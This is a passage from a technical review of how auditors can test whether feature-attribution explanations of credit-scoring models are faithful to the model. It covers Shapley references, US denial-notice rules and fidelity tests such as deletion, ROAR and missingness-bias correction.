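The value is 3.2 because 80% of the people with many cards have high utilisation, and $0.8 \times 4 = 3.2$. Both methods average over the two possible orders. The interventional method assigns 2 to utilisation and 0 to the number of cards. The conditional method assigns $\frac{1}{2}(2) + \frac{1}{2}(0.8) = 1.4$ to utilisation and $\frac{1}{2}(1.2) + \frac{1}{2}(0) = 0.6$ to the number of cards.

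Both calculations are correct, but they support different claims. The interventional numbers describe what the model does with each entry. The conditional numbers describe how far each fact shifts the score an observer would expect. The interventional method has its own weakness, because it can combine entries from two people into a file that nobody could have. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) give the example of credit limit, balance and utilisation. Utilisation is balance divided by credit limit, so replacing one of the three alone produces an impossible record, and they treat all three as a single block.

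An average is also ambiguous until the lender states its scale. If half of the comparable applicants have log-odds of 0 and half have log-odds of 4, the average log-odds is 2. Averaging their probabilities and then converting the result to log-odds gives 1.05.

### The three parts of a test specification

Once the claim is clear, the auditor can design a test for it. Shanklin and colleagues write a broad class of fidelity tests in one form:

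$$\text{Faith}_{\Sigma}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega; s)\bigr].$$

Here $e$ is the explanation, $x$ the applicant's file and $s$ the model's score. The distribution $\nu$ determines which comparisons $\omega$ the auditor makes. A comparison usually involves altering the file and rescoring it. The rule $\ell$ defines a favourable response from the model, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results into one number. Together, $\nu$, $\ell$ and $\mathcal{A}$ make up the test specification, $\Sigma$.

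The choice of comparisons can determine which attribution has the lower error. A test might predict each fall in the score from the attribution and average the squared errors. If the comparisons remove one feature at a time, the Shapley attribution of 3, 2.5, 2 and 2 is wrong by 2 for both history and utilisation, so its mean squared error is 2. The gradient, 3, 2.5, 4 and 4, makes no errors. If the only comparison removes all four features together, the Shapley attribution correctly predicts a fall of 9.5, whereas the gradient predicts 13.5.

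Which test result supports an explanation depends on how the auditor reads it. If naming two features means that the score depends on them, removing both should lower it a lot. Removing delinquency and utilisation lowers the score by 7, compared with 5.5 for delinquency and inquiries, so the first pair does better on this test. If naming two features means that they are enough to produce a high score, the score should stay high when the auditor keeps them and removes the rest. Delinquency and inquiries do better on this test, with a score of 5.5, compared with 3 for delinquency and utilisation.

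The rule for combining results also affects which errors a test detects. Doubling every number in the gradient gives 6, 5, 8 and 8. These still correlate perfectly with the falls from removing one feature at a time, so a test based on correlation gives the highest score, but the mean squared error rises from 0 to 11.8.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published criteria in this form. They also used a model with only four yes-or-no features to prove that three well-known criteria can rank explanations of the same prediction in opposite orders. They conclude that the criteria measure different quantities, and that the disagreement is not measurement error, because each rewritten criterion reproduces the original's ranking exactly. In their view, the shared requirement that an explanation describe the model accurately is incomplete until someone says what the explanation claims. They allow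 that some choices, including the reference used to replace removed features, might count as measurement decisions in some settings. The framework covers tests that rescore a fixed model, not tests that retrain it.

An auditor then has to justify the specification for the case at hand. Shanklin and colleagues base the justification on what the explanation is supposed to explain, the rules it must follow and the purposes it serves. They try this approach on the notices that US lenders send to declined applicants.

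### What a US lender must tell a declined applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that declines an application to state its specific reasons, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. Regulation B implements the Act, and the federal agency responsible for it, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), publishes an official interpretation. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a credit scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out any principal reason, even one whose relevance applicants would not see, such as "age of automobile".

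This rule counts against using conditional Shapley values as a basis for notices. In the example above, the number of cards had a conditional Shapley value of 0.6, even though the model did not use it to compute the score.

The notice can be brief. The interpretation sets no fixed number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. Another federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to list the key factors behind a credit score they used, but that list does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the denial.

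The CFPB gives two example methods for choosing reasons. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people at or slightly above the passing score, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if it produces "substantially similar" results. Both example methods assume each factor has its own score, as in a traditional scorecard. In the running example, short history has no score of its own because its effect depends entirely on utilisation.

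Two CFPB circulars applied these duties to newer models. The first, issued in 2022, covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms. The second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), told lenders not to rely on the checklist in the Bureau's sample forms if it did not include the specific and accurate reasons for their decision. The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with many other guidance documents. Its Federal Register notice (2025) called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said that the Bureau would not prioritise enforcement against firms that departed from the guidance during its review. The duties that the circulars interpreted come from the Act and Regulation B, and they remain.

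The CFPB then amended Regulation B in a final rule of 22 April 2026 that took effect on 21 July, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* says the rule removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal effects, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted special purpose credit programmes. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by the congressional watchdog, covers the same three subjects. None of them concerns the reasons for a denial, and the CFPB still lists notification of adverse action among Regulation B's topics. A separate rule of 1 May 2026 dropped denial reasons from the data that lenders report about small-business lending, but reporting that data is a different duty from telling applicants why they were declined.

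### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nair and colleagues turn a declined application into a list of reasons in four steps:

1. Choose an approved reference applicant.
2. Calculate the difference in log-odds of default between the declined applicant and the reference.
3. Divide that difference among the features with Baseline Shapley, treating highly correlated features as one factor.
4. Report the factors with the largest contributions.

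Grouping correlated features makes the reasons easier to read and the calculation less likely to use unrealistic combinations, for which the model may be unreliable. The calculation needs up to $2^K$ scores for $K$ separate features, which the team considers manageable for about 20 features. Wells Fargo later filed a patent application for the procedure.

The demonstration uses simulated data on 50,000 credit card customers, with ten features for each. A neural network predicts the risk of default, and its prediction cannot fall as, for example, the number of overdue accounts increases. The lender declines anyone with a predicted default probability above 25%. One declined applicant has a predicted probability of 29.4%, compared with 1.6% for the reference applicant, built from the 75th percentile of each feature.

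Credit age accounts for 59.5% of the difference between them. Inquiries in the past 12 months account for 31.2%, and credit card inquiries in the past 24 months for another 5.7%. The two inquiry features are highly correlated, so the team combines them. Credit age then accounts for 59.4% and inquiries for 36.2%, and these become the two reasons.

The choice of reference also strongly influences the result. In log-odds, the declined applicant is at $-0.876$, the cut-off at $-1.099$ and the reference at $-4.117$. The procedure therefore divides up a gap of 3.24, although the applicant missed approval by only 0.22. About 93% of the gap lies on the approved side of the cut-off. Most of the attribution explains why the applicant is riskier than an excellent customer, which is also true of many approved customers.

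### Choosing the approved applicant

Nair and colleagues allow other references. They describe a common practice of setting each feature at or near its best value, but suggest that a percentile such as the median is more reasonable. They also consider the approved point closest to the applicant, which would show the smallest changes needed for approval. But that point depends on an estimated boundary and differs for each applicant, so a lender may find it hard to explain to many customers. The lender could also restrict the search to features that applicants can change.

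Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval boundary. A denial notice explains why the lender declined someone instead of approving them, so the natural comparison is with someone who was narrowly approved. The first example method in the official interpretation uses this comparison. Congress also intended the notices to help people see where they fell short, and a comparison with a very strong applicant can highlight differences that did not decide the case. This is a good argument against the 1.6% reference, but it does not make a reference near the boundary mandatory, because the second example method uses the average for all applicants.

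Requiring the reference to be near the boundary also does not determine which one to use. The lender in the running example declines anyone who scores 7 or more, and people can come close to that score in different ways. The table gives the denied applicant's Baseline Shapley values against five approved references.

| Problems in the approved reference's file | Reference's score | Delinquency | Inquiries | Short history | High utilisation |
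|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Short history only | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 4 |
| All except delinquency | 6.5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All except high utilisation | 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Delinquency and inquiries only | 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The last three references all belong to people who passed fairly narrowly, but they produce three different explanations. Delinquency is the only reason in one and does not appear in the other two.

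Sudjianto, who was also on the Wells Fargo team, and Burakov found a similar reversal in simulated credit records. A declined applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. When the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, delinquency contributed most to the gap. When the applicant was compared with people who had passed with more similar delinquency histories, and who used 27% of their revolving credit on average, revolving credit use contributed most. The applicant's file and the model were the same both times. A lender that could choose the comparison group after seeing the results could therefore also choose which reason came first.

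### Which two reasons to give

Suppose the lender uses the reference with no problems and can give only two reasons. Under the Wells Fargo procedure, it would list delinquency and inquiries, which contribute 3 and 2.5. Yet correcting either history or utilisation alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors.

Shanklin and colleagues show which test of a notice would justify the procedure's choice. The test replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the reference's values. In the running example, each single factor and each group of three has a weight of 1/11, and each pair has a weight of 1/22. For every group, the auditor records how far the score falls and what fraction of the notice's reasons the group contains. The notice's mark is the correlation between the two. A notice naming delinquency and inquiries gets 0.69, one naming delinquency and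 history gets 0.60, and one naming history and utilisation gets 0.43. Ranking notices by this mark always gives the same order as ranking them by the average Shapley contribution of the factors they name, so a lender that reports the largest contributions implicitly accepts this test.

The argument for this ranking is that it counts the shared 4 points only once. Listing history and utilisation at 4 points each would imply that they cause 8 points of harm, but correcting both removes only 4. Correcting both delinquency and inquiries removes 5.5. If "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility for the gap, then the principal reasons are delinquency and inquiries.

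The argument for naming history and utilisation is based on what the applicant can do with the notice. If the lender has the wrong utilisation figure, a notice that omits utilisation gives the applicant no reason to check it. The notice instead names the inquiries, and removing those alone leaves a score of 7, which is still a denial under the cut-off. Correcting any one of the other three problems would lead to approval.

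However, ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can miss factors that matter. Shanklin and colleagues consider a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. Suppose the model added 4 points for a short history or high utilisation, and the applicant had both. Correcting only one would change nothing, so this rule would give neither factor any weight, although correcting both would remove the 4 points. Baseline Shapley would give each factor 2 points.

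A lender could instead look for the two factors that would lower the score most if both were corrected. In the original model, this produces a third possible notice.

| Rule for choosing two reasons | Reasons named | Score after correcting both |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Shapley contributions | Delinquency and inquiries | 4 |
| Largest fall when corrected alone | Short history and high utilisation | 5.5 |
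| Largest fall when corrected together | Delinquency, plus either short history or high utilisation | 2.5 |

Joint correction produces the lowest score, but it does not determine whether to name history or utilisation. Naming utilisation would be more useful to an applicant who can pay down a card balance but cannot quickly acquire a longer credit history, though that reason comes from the applicant's options rather than from the model.

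Some of this conflict comes from the limit of two reasons, which the law does not impose. The denied applicant has only four problems, and a notice could list them all. The lender could also treat history and utilisation as one factor, which would then contribute 4 and come first on the list. Nair and colleagues use the same calculation, although they group features that are correlated rather than features that interact. In a model with dozens of factors, listing them all would not work, and the lender would again have to decide how to rank joint effects.

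The official interpretation forbids leaving out a principal reason, but does not specify whether a factor is principal because of its share of the gap or because of the effect of correcting it. It accepts methods whose results are "substantially similar" to those of its two examples, but does not specify how to apply the examples when a factor has no separate score. The lender is also left to decide which passing applicants to use, how to group features, and whether to report an interaction as one reason or two.

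## Testing whether the explanation matches the model

The auditor can run the test once the claim and the test specification are settled. Most fidelity tests check one explanation of one decision by rescoring altered versions of the applicant's file. Model randomisation, label randomisation and removal with retraining alter the model and evaluate the explainer over many cases. An explainer can pass all three and still explain a particular denial badly, so an auditor reviewing that denial also needs a test that rescores altered versions of the file.

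| Test | What the auditor does | Good result | What it judges | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Removes the features that the explanation names | The score falls a lot | One explanation | Two scores |
| Sufficiency | Keeps only the named features | The score falls little | One explanation | Two scores |
| Infidelity | Compares predicted falls in the score with actual falls | Small squared error | One explanation | One score per comparison, plus the original |
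| Correlation | Checks whether larger attributions go with larger falls | Close to 1 | One explanation | One score per comparison, plus the original |
| Deletion curve | Removes features one by one, the most important first | The score falls early | One explanation | One score per step, plus the original |
| Insertion curve | Starts from the reference and restores features in the same order | The score rises early | One explanation | One score per step, plus the reference |
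| Model randomisation | Gives the model random weights and reruns the explainer | The attributions change | The explainer | New attributions for each randomised model |
| Label randomisation | Trains a model on shuffled outcomes and reruns the explainer | The attributions change | The explainer | At least one extra training run |
| Removal with retraining (ROAR) | Removes top-ranked features from every case and retrains | Accuracy falls | The explainer | Often more than a hundred training runs |

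### Removing the named reasons, or keeping only them

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency suit explanations that name a few features without giving numbers, as a denial notice does. DeYoung and colleagues designed both for highlighted words in text. In the notation of Shanklin and colleagues, $R$ is the set of named features, $x^{\setminus R}$ is the file with those features replaced by the reference's values, and $x^{R}$ is the file that keeps only those features:

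$$\text{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R}).$$

Higher comprehensiveness is better. Sufficiency measures a loss, so lower is better. DeYoung and colleagues used the probability of the predicted class for $s$, while the scores below are in log-odds.

| Reasons named | Score after removing them | Comprehensiveness | Score when only they remain | Sufficiency loss |
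|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Delinquency and short history | 2.5 | 7 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Short history and high utilisation | 5.5 | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |

Comprehensiveness prefers delinquency and history, whereas sufficiency prefers delinquency and inquiries.

The two results together can reveal an interaction. If the named features do not interact with the others, comprehensiveness and sufficiency loss add up to the whole gap of 9.5, as they do in the first and third rows. In the second row they add up to 13.5, which is 4 points more, because the notice names only one of two interacting features and both results include the interaction's effect. An auditor can run this check without seeing the formula, using three rescored files (the two altered files and the reference).

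Converting the scores to probabilities would change the size of these results but not their order, because higher log-odds always mean a higher probability. The order can change, however, when a test averages several falls in the score. The number of reasons removed also affects the result, since removing more of them usually lowers the score further. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also averaged the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

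### Predicting how far the score falls

An attribution with numbers makes a stronger claim, which the auditor can test by comparing predicted and actual falls. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, proposed infidelity for this purpose:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $\phi$ is the attribution and $I$ is the change that the auditor subtracts from the file. For the denied applicant, $I$ has a 1 for each problem removed and a 0 for the rest, so $\phi^{\top} I$ is the sum of the attributions for the removed problems. The table extends the earlier comparison between the Baseline Shapley values (3, 2.5, 2 and 2) and the effects of removing one feature at a time (3, 2.5, 4 and 4). These effects equal the entries of the gradient.

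| Features replaced | Mean squared error, Shapley | Mean squared error, one-at-a-time effects |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature alone | 2 | 0 |
| History and utilisation together | 0 | 16 |
| All sixteen combinations, equally weighted | 2 | 4 |

The one-at-a-time effects do badly in the second row because they include the shared 4 points twice. If the auditor mixes the comparisons in the first two rows, Shapley values do better than one-at-a-time effects when the joint replacement has more than one-ninth of the weight.

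A third attribution, of 3.4, 2.9, 2.4 and 2.4, has the lowest possible error over all sixteen combinations, at 1.2. Yet removing the delinquency lowers the score by exactly 3 in every file, so 3.4 is the wrong value for its effect. The formula for infidelity has no constant term, so the best fit attributes part of an interaction to delinquency and inquiries, which play no role in it. An explainer designed to minimise infidelity could therefore misstate the simplest effect in the model.

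Yeh and colleagues showed that many existing explainers minimise infidelity, each for a different choice of $I$. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that this can bias tests. If a test draws random changes from a normal distribution and squares the errors, it repeats the calculation LIME uses to produce its explanation, so it favours LIME. As the changes shrink towards zero, the test favours the gradient instead, and a certain weighting of feature combinations favours SHAP. The auditor should therefore derive the comparisons from the claim before choosing an explainer.

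A correlation test is more lenient, because it asks only whether larger attributions go with larger falls. Bhatt, Weller and Moura's version replaces every set $S$ of a fixed size, or a random sample of such sets, and calculates

$$\text{Corr}_{S}\Bigl(s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S}),\ \sum_{j \in S} \phi_j\Bigr).$$

The size of the sets can decide the result.

| Number of features replaced at once | Correlation, Shapley | Correlation, one-at-a-time effects |
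|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.45 | −0.34 |
| 3 | 0.95 | −0.92 |

The model, the file and both attributions are the same in every row. A lender could make Shapley values look almost perfect by reporting only the last row, or worse than useless by reporting only the first. In *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*, Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) review 65 papers and warn that fidelity results for tabular data often change with the test's settings. A good result may therefore come from the test and not from the explanation.

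Comparisons of credit tools also depend on such choices. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness: Insights from Consumer Lending*, published in 2023 by the US research organisation FinRegLab with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, compares tools for explaining credit denials. According to Shanklin and colleagues, it assessed the disclosed reasons using criteria other than those they examined, so a tool's standing in that comparison does not predict its infidelity or comprehensiveness.

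### Removing features in order

Some explanations claim only to rank the features. A deletion curve tests the ranking by removing the top feature, then the top two, and so on, and recording the score each time. Samek and colleagues summarised the curve by its average fall, the area over the perturbation curve:

$$\text{AOPC}_L = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl[s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S_k})\bigr],$$

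where $S_k$ contains the $k$ top-ranked features and $L$ is the number of steps. They applied it to images, replacing blocks of nine by nine pixels with random values and averaging over the random draws. An insertion curve runs the other way. It starts from the reference, restores the top-ranked features first and averages the scores.

The first order in the table follows the Shapley values, the second follows the one-at-a-time effects, and the third follows neither. Breaking the ties between history and utilisation the other way would not change the results.

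| Order of features | Deletion: average fall | Insertion: average score |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries, history, utilisation | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| History, utilisation, delinquency, inquiries | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| History, delinquency, inquiries, utilisation | 6.0 | 3.6 |

The third order has the best deletion result and the worst insertion result. It puts history first and utilisation last, although the two have identical roles in the model. Removing history cancels the interaction immediately, and utilisation then contributes nothing, so deletion works best when utilisation is removed last. Insertion cannot restore any of the 4 points until both are present, which in this order happens only at the last step. An explainer that correctly treats history and utilisation alike cannot get the best deletion result here.

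The result also depends on the number of steps. The order that starts with history and utilisation is ahead of the Shapley order after one deletion, with a fall of 4 against 3, but behind it after all four.

### Scrambling the model

Randomisation tests check whether the explainer's output depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two such tests for image models, where attributions are heatmaps called saliency maps.

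In the model randomisation test, the auditor replaces the trained weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and reruns the explainer on the same inputs. In the label randomisation test, the auditor shuffles the outcomes among the training cases, so that some people who repaid appear as defaulters, and trains a new model. Adebayo and colleagues trained such a model to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled data. A model can do this only by memorising the cases, and theirs did no better than guessing on new images. If an explainer produces much the same attributions for the original model as for either randomised model, its attributions are not evidence of what the original model learned.

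The usual measure of similarity is the rank correlation between the attributions before and after scrambling. Image researchers also use measures of visual structure, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). It lists Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as methods whose maps did not depend on the model's weights or its training data. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods Adebayo and colleagues tested fully passed. It also reports that the measures sometimes rated two maps as different when they looked almost the same to a person, so an auditor should state the measure and the pass mark in advance.

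In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that passed gradients back through the network unmodified, including DeepLIFT, responded to random weights. A failure can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these images. An auditor should therefore run the test on the kind of data the lender uses, rather than rely on a published result from photographs.

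For the credit model, suppose random weights give 1 point for delinquency, 4 for inquiries and 2 for history and utilisation together. The Shapley values for delinquency, inquiries, history and utilisation change to 1, 4, 1 and 1, and the one-at-a-time effects change to 1, 4, 2 and 2. Both methods pass because their results change with the weights, while an explainer that attributes every denial to delinquency fails. The test cannot determine whether the value for history in the original model should have been 2 or 4.

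### Files that no applicant could have

Every test that rescores a file relies on the model's outputs for files the auditor made up. Some of these files are off-manifold inputs, meaning they are unlike any real case and the model never trained on them.

Suppose every past applicant with a delinquency also had a run of inquiries. The lender's data would provide no evidence of how to score a delinquency without inquiries. A second model could match the lender's on every real file and still score such a file 5 points lower. Removing the inquiries from the denied applicant's file lowers the score by 2.5 points in the lender's model and by 7.5 in the second. Inquiries therefore have the largest one-at-a-time effect of any feature in the second model, even though both models would score every past applicant the same. The 7.5-point drop correctly describes the second model's formula, but it isn't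 evidence of how that model treats the people it has scored.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a similar effect in a model that detects brain tumours. It correctly labelled a scan as showing a tumour. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, it switched to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. A deletion test would treat those parts as important evidence of a tumour. The researchers call this missingness bias, and measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class on altered and on clean inputs:

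$$\text{Bias}(f) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\text{Class}(f(x'))\ \Big\|\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\text{Class}(f(x))\Bigr).$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of frequencies match. If a model labels half of the clean scans as tumours but only 10% of the altered ones, the bias is $0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} + 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} \approx 0.37$. An auditor can calculate this by blanking random entries in a sample of files, without needing any explanations. A high value suggests that any deletion test on that model may be unreliable, although some shift is natural when the blanked entries contained real evidence.

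Adding noise to the features instead of replacing them creates a different problem. Rawal and colleagues consider a model that predicts yes whenever the first of two features is above zero, and a case in which that feature is 2. Small amounts of noise never change the prediction, so the test gives a score of zero to both an explanation that identifies the right feature and one that identifies the wrong feature. Only larger amounts of noise can distinguish the two explanations, but they are more likely to produce cases unlike the real data.

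### What changed when the explainers obeyed the rules of the data

In some fields, an auditor can specify which records are impossible. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that detect attacks on computer networks. For example, the longest packet in a connection cannot be shorter than the average packet, and fields that apply only to TCP, one of the internet's main protocols, must be zero for other traffic.

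They prove that if an explainer queries the model only on records that satisfy the rules, two models with the same outputs on those records must get the same explanation. Every output the explainer uses has to match, so for Integrated Gradients the models must have the same gradients as well as the same scores. They also define a leakage rate, the share of the explainer's queries that break a rule. In the credit example, four of the sixteen records used in the exact Shapley calculation break a rule by having a delinquency without inquiries, so the leakage rate is 25%.

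The experiments compared standard explainers with rule-aware versions on four datasets and three types of model. Rule-aware LIME repaired its random neighbours before scoring them. Rule-aware SHAP compared each case with harmless traffic, and its kernel version also repaired the mixed records. Rule-aware Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT used a real record near the decision boundary as their reference instead of a row of zeros. Both versions were tested for fidelity in the same way, by replacing the top-ranked features with their average values and correlating the size of the attributions with the fall in the score for the true class.

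| Model and explainer | Standard version | Rule-aware version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.63 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.28 | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Neural network, Integrated Gradients | 0.57 | 0.43 | −0.14 |
| Neural network, DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.54 | +0.03 |
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.79 | 0.80 | +0.01 |
| Random forest, LIME | 0.38 | 0.49 | +0.11 |
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.58 | 0.71 | +0.13 |
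| XGBoost, LIME | 0.23 | 0.18 | −0.05 |

These figures are averages over the four datasets. (Random forests and XGBoost both combine many decision trees.) LIME's correlation changed sign in five of the twelve individual comparisons, including all four for the neural network. It went from 0.49 to −0.30 on one dataset and from −0.05 to 0.20 on another. DeepLIFT also overtook Integrated Gradients as the second-ranked explainer for the neural network.

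LIME's lower scores with the rules do not show that the rules made it less accurate, because the test still filled in plain averages, which can break the same rules. A rule-aware explanation may therefore have scored lower for failing to predict the model's behaviour on impossible records. El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not measure how often the averages broke the rules. Each rule-aware version could also change the sampling, the reference and the repairs together, so their separate effects are unknown. The study gives no uncertainty estimates for the correlations. It does establish that a fidelity figure is hard to interpret unless the auditor knows which records the explainer and the test used.

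Following the rules also takes longer. For the neural network, the average time for a LIME explanation rose from 92 milliseconds to 1.7 seconds. The delay is minor for an audit of a few thousand files, but it may matter to a lender that explains every decision immediately.

### Using realistic replacements

The obvious remedy is to test only records that follow the same rules as the data. If a delinquency never occurs without inquiries, the auditor can remove the delinquency alone or both together, but not the inquiries alone. This excludes the 7.5-point effect, but the auditor can no longer directly measure what inquiries contribute when the applicant has a delinquency, because removing both gives only their joint effect of 5.5 points. Repairing an altered record has the same drawback, because the repair may change several features when the auditor meant to change one.

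AXE, a test by Rawal and colleagues, uses real cases instead of made-up files. It takes an explanation's top features, finds the cases most similar to the applicant on those features alone, and predicts the model's decision for the applicant from its decisions on those cases. An explainer does well if these predictions are usually right across the dataset.

AXE was tested on models that based their decisions on a protected characteristic, such as sex or race, but not when given the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP create. A good test should rate explanations that name the protected characteristic above those that name a harmless one. AXE did so in all ten experiments. A test that adds noise to the important features failed in three, and one that adds noise to the unimportant features failed in seven.

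This is strong evidence that noise tests can be misled, but AXE measures how well the features in an explanation predict the model's decisions, whether or not the model uses them, so it doesn't test fidelity to the formula. In the earlier example, the number of credit cards tracked utilisation but the lender's model ignored it. AXE could therefore favour an explanation based on the number of cards, even though the lender could not give that reason in a US denial notice.

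### Retraining after removal

Another remedy is to let the model learn from altered inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR:

1. Run the explainer on every training and test case.
2. In each case, replace a share of the top-ranked features with an uninformative constant.
3. Train a new model on the altered training cases and measure its accuracy on the altered test cases.
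4. Repeat for larger shares and for other explainers.

A larger fall in accuracy means the explainer was better at finding useful features. The new model is trained and tested on the same kind of altered data, so the fall can no longer be due to unfamiliar inputs.

This test requires many training runs. Hooker and colleagues trained five models for every combination of explainer and removal level. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight explainers at five levels, with three repeats, for a total of 120 runs. That was too many for ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs, so the researchers used the much smaller CIFAR-10. Credit models usually train far faster than image models, so the number of runs is less of an obstacle for a lender.

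A harder problem for an auditor is that ROAR retrains the model, so it no longer tests the lender's. *GANMEX* (2020) describes deletion tests as measuring one particular model, and ROAR as more an indicator of how well an explainer finds the key features in the dataset. Suppose the lender's data recorded the same delinquency twice, under two names, and the model used only the first. Removing the first and retraining would not reduce accuracy, because the new model would use the second. ROAR would then give a correct explanation a low score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is removed.

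Redundancy may also explain a result in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021). When Integrated Gradients and two other explainers were used to choose which pixels to remove, retrained models kept their original accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. The explainers may have chosen unimportant pixels, or the remaining pixels may have contained the same information, and ROAR alone cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

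The removal can also leave information behind. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained model can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. The same could happen with credit files. Suppose the auditor replaces top-ranked delinquency entries, which are either 0 or 1, with the average of 0.2. If the explainer ranks delinquency highly mainly for people with a delinquency, then 0.2 marks those people, and the retrained model recovers the information the auditor tried to remove.

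Smooth heatmaps may also have an unfair advantage. In the 2021 experiments, smoothing one explainer's maps brought its results level with the best two. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reported a persistent bias towards blurry attributions in ROAR and in a related test, ROAD. Blur has no direct counterpart in a credit file, where neighbouring columns need not be related, so this objection matters less for lenders than the one about redundant features.

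### Training the model to expect gaps

A developer can prepare a model for removal tests by training it on inputs with random parts missing. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) did this with RoBERTa, a language model, by hiding random words while fine-tuning it for each task. Performance did not fall on any of 16 datasets, and a statistical check confirmed that texts with hidden words had become normal inputs for the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to a language model's original training. It counts an explanation as faithful only if the explanation predicts the effect of a change within a stated tolerance, and it considers only the kinds of change the model was trained on.

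A lender could likewise blank random entries while training its credit model. This would change what the test measures, because a blank would mean "unknown", not "no delinquency". Removing an entry would show how much the lender's knowledge of it mattered, whereas a denial notice compares the applicant with someone who was approved. The lender would also have to train the model this way before using it, because if an auditor fine-tunes a copy of a finished model, the results describe the copy and not the model in use.

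*F-Fidelity* (2024) makes that compromise to fix two of ROAR's problems. It fine-tunes the model once on randomly masked inputs, without consulting any explanation, so the masks carry no information about how an explainer ranked the features. During the test it removes only a random part of the features being tested, which keeps the altered inputs close to those used in fine-tuning. The same fine-tuned model can be used to test every explainer, whereas ROAR needs new models for each. In experiments on images, time series and text, the researchers deliberately made explainers worse by known amounts, and F-Fidelity ranked them consistently better than earlier tests did. It can also estimate how many features a correct explanation should contain, because its result stays level over ranges of mask size whose length depends on the size of the explanation.

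### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and correct its outputs. Their method, MCal, takes the model's raw class scores $z$ for an altered input and applies

$$R(z) = Wz + b.$$

The method fits the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that the corrected prediction for the altered input is as close as possible to the model's original prediction for the complete input. For $m$ classes, this requires only $m^2 + m$ numbers, and the fitting problem is convex, so the procedure can't get stuck in a false optimum. Since the bias grows with the amount removed, the researchers recommend a separate correction for each removal rate, such as 10% or 20%.

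In tests on medical images, medical questions and tabular health records, MCal consistently reduced missingness bias and often matched or beat methods that retrain or redesign the model. On brain scans, LIME and SHAP explanations had a lower sufficiency loss after the correction. MCal needs only the model's outputs, so an outside auditor could use it without access to the model's weights.

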